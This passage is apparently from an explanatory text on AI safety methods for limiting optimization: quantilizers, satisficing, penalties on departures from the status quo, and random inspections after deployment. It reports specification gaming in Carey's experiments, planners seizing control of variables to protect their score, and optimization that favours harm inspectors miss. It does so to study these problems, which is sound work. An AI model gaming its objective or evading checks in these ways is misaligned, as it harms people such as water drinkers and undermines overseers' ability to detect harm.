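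For the same worst-case factor, the quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-n sampling. If task value is normally distributed, a random plan from the top 1% scores on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 plans scores 2.51. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among methods that keep to the same limit on harm.

Developers of language models already use the best-of-$n$ method, in which they draw several replies to a question and a reward model chooses one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that drawing more replies worsens over-optimization.

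How much to limit the search depends on what a disaster would cost. In the earlier example, one passing plan in 10,000 leaves out the chemical that stops lead pipes from corroding and saves an extra $10 million. Suppose the resulting poisoning costs the region $1 billion.

| Rule for choosing a plan | Chance that it leaves out the chemical | Expected saving | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
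| Any passing plan at random | 0.01% | $0 | −$0.1 million |
| Random plan from the cheapest 20% | 0.05% | $1.4 million | +$0.9 million |
| From the cheapest 10% | 0.1% | $1.8 million | +$0.8 million |
| From the cheapest 1% | 1% | $2.7 million | −$7.3 million |
| From the cheapest 0.1% | 10% | $4.1 million | −$96 million |

This matches what Marklund and colleagues found about capability in general, that the right limit averts catastrophe and still yields value. But finding the best share in this table required knowing how likely and how severe the poisoning would be, and nobody knows either for a harm they haven't thought of.

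### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. If one in 100 ordinary plans causes a disaster, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may cause one every time. Washington's water supplier chose a standard treatment, so a quantilizer that imitated water suppliers might well have chosen it too, and lead levels would still have risen.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the planner quantilizes separately at each of $T$ steps, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can grow by a factor of $(1/q)^T$, which is ten billion when $q = 0.1$ and $T = 10$. Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but it requires a baseline distribution over complete plans. Small risks also add up over repeated use, though less severely. A utility that makes a new plan every week for 20 years, with a one in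 ten thousand chance of disaster each time, has about a 10% chance of at least one disaster.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens if plans can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. The two may cancel out in the baseline, so its average harm looks small even if some plans are terrible. Suppose the baseline's average hidden harm is $k$ and no plan has a hidden benefit greater than $c$. Carey's bound then becomes

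$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $k = 1$ illness, $c = 10$ and $q = 0.01$, the bound is 1,090 illnesses, compared with 100 without the hidden benefits. If hidden benefits have no limit, the quantilizer loses its guarantee. Unless something else limits the possible harm, only copying the baseline exactly still has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people performing them as the baseline. Each task's training score left out part of what the designer wanted. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the program that maximized its score leaned until it fell over. In the other tasks, a car stayed on a hill without going to the finish line, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers.

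In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the designer's true goal than the programs that maximized the score. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of recordings clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so the practical results did not follow the theory closely. One reason may be that the programs had only a sample of human behaviour and learned to copy it imperfectly.

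Another objection is the loss of performance. A critic has calculated that a quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its plan in only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, give or take a constant. For $q = 0.01$, that is less than seven bits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, concludes that limiting the amount of optimization would not be worth the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere and not only where the danger is. However, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which proves that catastrophic objectives exist for a wide class of alignment tests, names quantilizers as one possible way forward.

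### Settling for good enough

A planner can also stop once it has a plan that meets a set standard, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that nothing is left to optimize there. People can also give the task a standard that can be fully met. The utility could ask for any plan that costs at most 5,250 instead of the cheapest one. The plan that gives every district 10 units would qualify because it costs 5,247.5.

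A target alone doesn't prevent the planner from choosing the cheapest plan, which also meets it. Standard software for linear problems tends to return extreme plans even when a moderate one would meet the target. A safer method is to draw plans one at a time from a baseline distribution and accept the first that meets the target, which gives a random plan from those that qualify. If the qualifying plans make up a share $q$ of the baseline, this method is a quantilizer, and the factor of $1/q$ applies.

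The target must also be high enough to allow harmless plans. Every plan that costs 5,207 or less harms somebody, so a target set slightly too low would force the planner to do harm.

When the result is uncertain, a planner can still maximize its chance of success. A planner that maximizes its chance of staying within budget benefits from every cut in cost, just like one that minimizes cost. Dalrymple has proposed that a plan's score should stop rising once its probability of success reaches a reasonable level, such as 98%. A reader of a discussion of quantilizers objected that even a system with a modest goal may come into conflict with people if preventing them from interfering is the surest way to reach that goal.

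A satisficing planner, which only needs an acceptable plan, could also hand the job to a strong maximizer and accept the result. According to MIRI, a quantilizer would avoid this if such a handover is highly unusual under its baseline.

### Penalizing departures from the status quo

Dalrymple has also proposed lowering a plan's score according to how far it moves the world from the *status quo*, meaning the course events would take if no powerful AI system acted. This is meant to keep the planner from changing anything its task doesn't require it to change.

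Whether a penalty on change prevents hidden harm depends on which variables it covers. A penalty on changes in the mean concentration does nothing, because the harmless and harmful plans have the same mean. Suppose instead that every district currently gets 10 units, and the penalty is 0.05 for each unit by which any district's concentration changes. Moving one unit of contaminant from a district with cheap treatment to one with expensive treatment saves at most 0.099, but it changes two districts by one unit each and so incurs a penalty of 0.1. The planner therefore keeps the even plan.

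The same penalty does nothing if the status quo is untreated water at 60 units, because every plan with a mean of 10 that raises no district above 60 then changes the concentrations by the same total of 5,000 units, however unevenly. If we square each district's change before adding them up, the total is 250,000 for the even plan and 299,200 for the cheapest, so a large enough penalty protects people again. A penalty that works from one starting point can fail from another, and it isn't obvious beforehand which measure of distance is right.

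Readers of the proposal asked Dalrymple how he would define the distance. They also noted that nearly everything a useful system does has countless small effects on later events. A penalty strict enough to prevent manipulation of people might therefore prevent useful work too.

Dalrymple pointed out another difficulty. A planner that loses score whenever something departs from its expected course can protect its score by taking control of that thing and holding it on course. He proposed making the world model very uncertain about what people will decide. The planner then can't identify an expected course, and the best way to limit the largest possible departure is to leave people alone. The readers did not see how this would stop interference while still letting the system do its job.

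One reader suggested calculating the score as if all the irrelevant variables had followed their status-quo course. The planner would then gain nothing by controlling them, but it would also gain nothing by keeping them as they are, so a planner that ignores lead could still let lead levels rise.

### Random checks after deployment

Polluters and officials could exploit the air and river monitors because they knew when and where somebody would measure. Inspectors who pick the time and place at random remove that knowledge. They can also measure in fine detail, since they measure only a few cases.

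If harm affects a share $w$ of cases, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss it is $(1-w)^k$. When $w$ is small, an inspector needs about $3/w$ checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful case. The last two rows of the table use the therapy chatbot, where 2% of users are gameable, and assume that all replies to those users are harmful and that the inspector would recognize the harm.

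| Harm | Share of cases | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful water in 16 of 100 districts | 16% | 18 |
| Harmful water in one district | 1% | 299 |
| Harmful replies among therapy conversations | 2% | 149 |
| The same replies among all conversations, if 1% are therapy | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Sampling separately within risky kinds of conversation reduces the work by a factor of 100 in the chatbot example. The inspector must also see the notes about the user.

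Inspections can add the penalty that the planner's objective lacks. Leaving the most expensive district untreated saves $220 compared with the cheapest harmless plan. If each plan runs for a year and inspectors visit five random districts in that time, they have a 5% chance of finding the untreated one. A fine of more than $4,400 would then outweigh the saving on average. The fine affects the choice of plan only if the planner's objective includes it and its world model includes the inspections.

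Random checks can limit how long harm continues but can't prevent it, because people drink the water before the inspectors arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If that verification includes the results of the random checks, any harm they detect lasts no longer than one period. This is reasonable protection against a contaminant that makes people ill slowly, but it doesn't protect against immediate, irreversible harm.

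Random checks also find only what inspectors test for, so measuring the contaminant in 299 random homes will not reveal lead. Tracking health outcomes, for example through blood samples or hospital admissions, covers more causes, but it takes longer and makes it harder to tell what went wrong. If developers then train the planner to avoid whatever the inspectors report, the search will favour harm that inspectors don't recognize, as it did with the booking chatbot.
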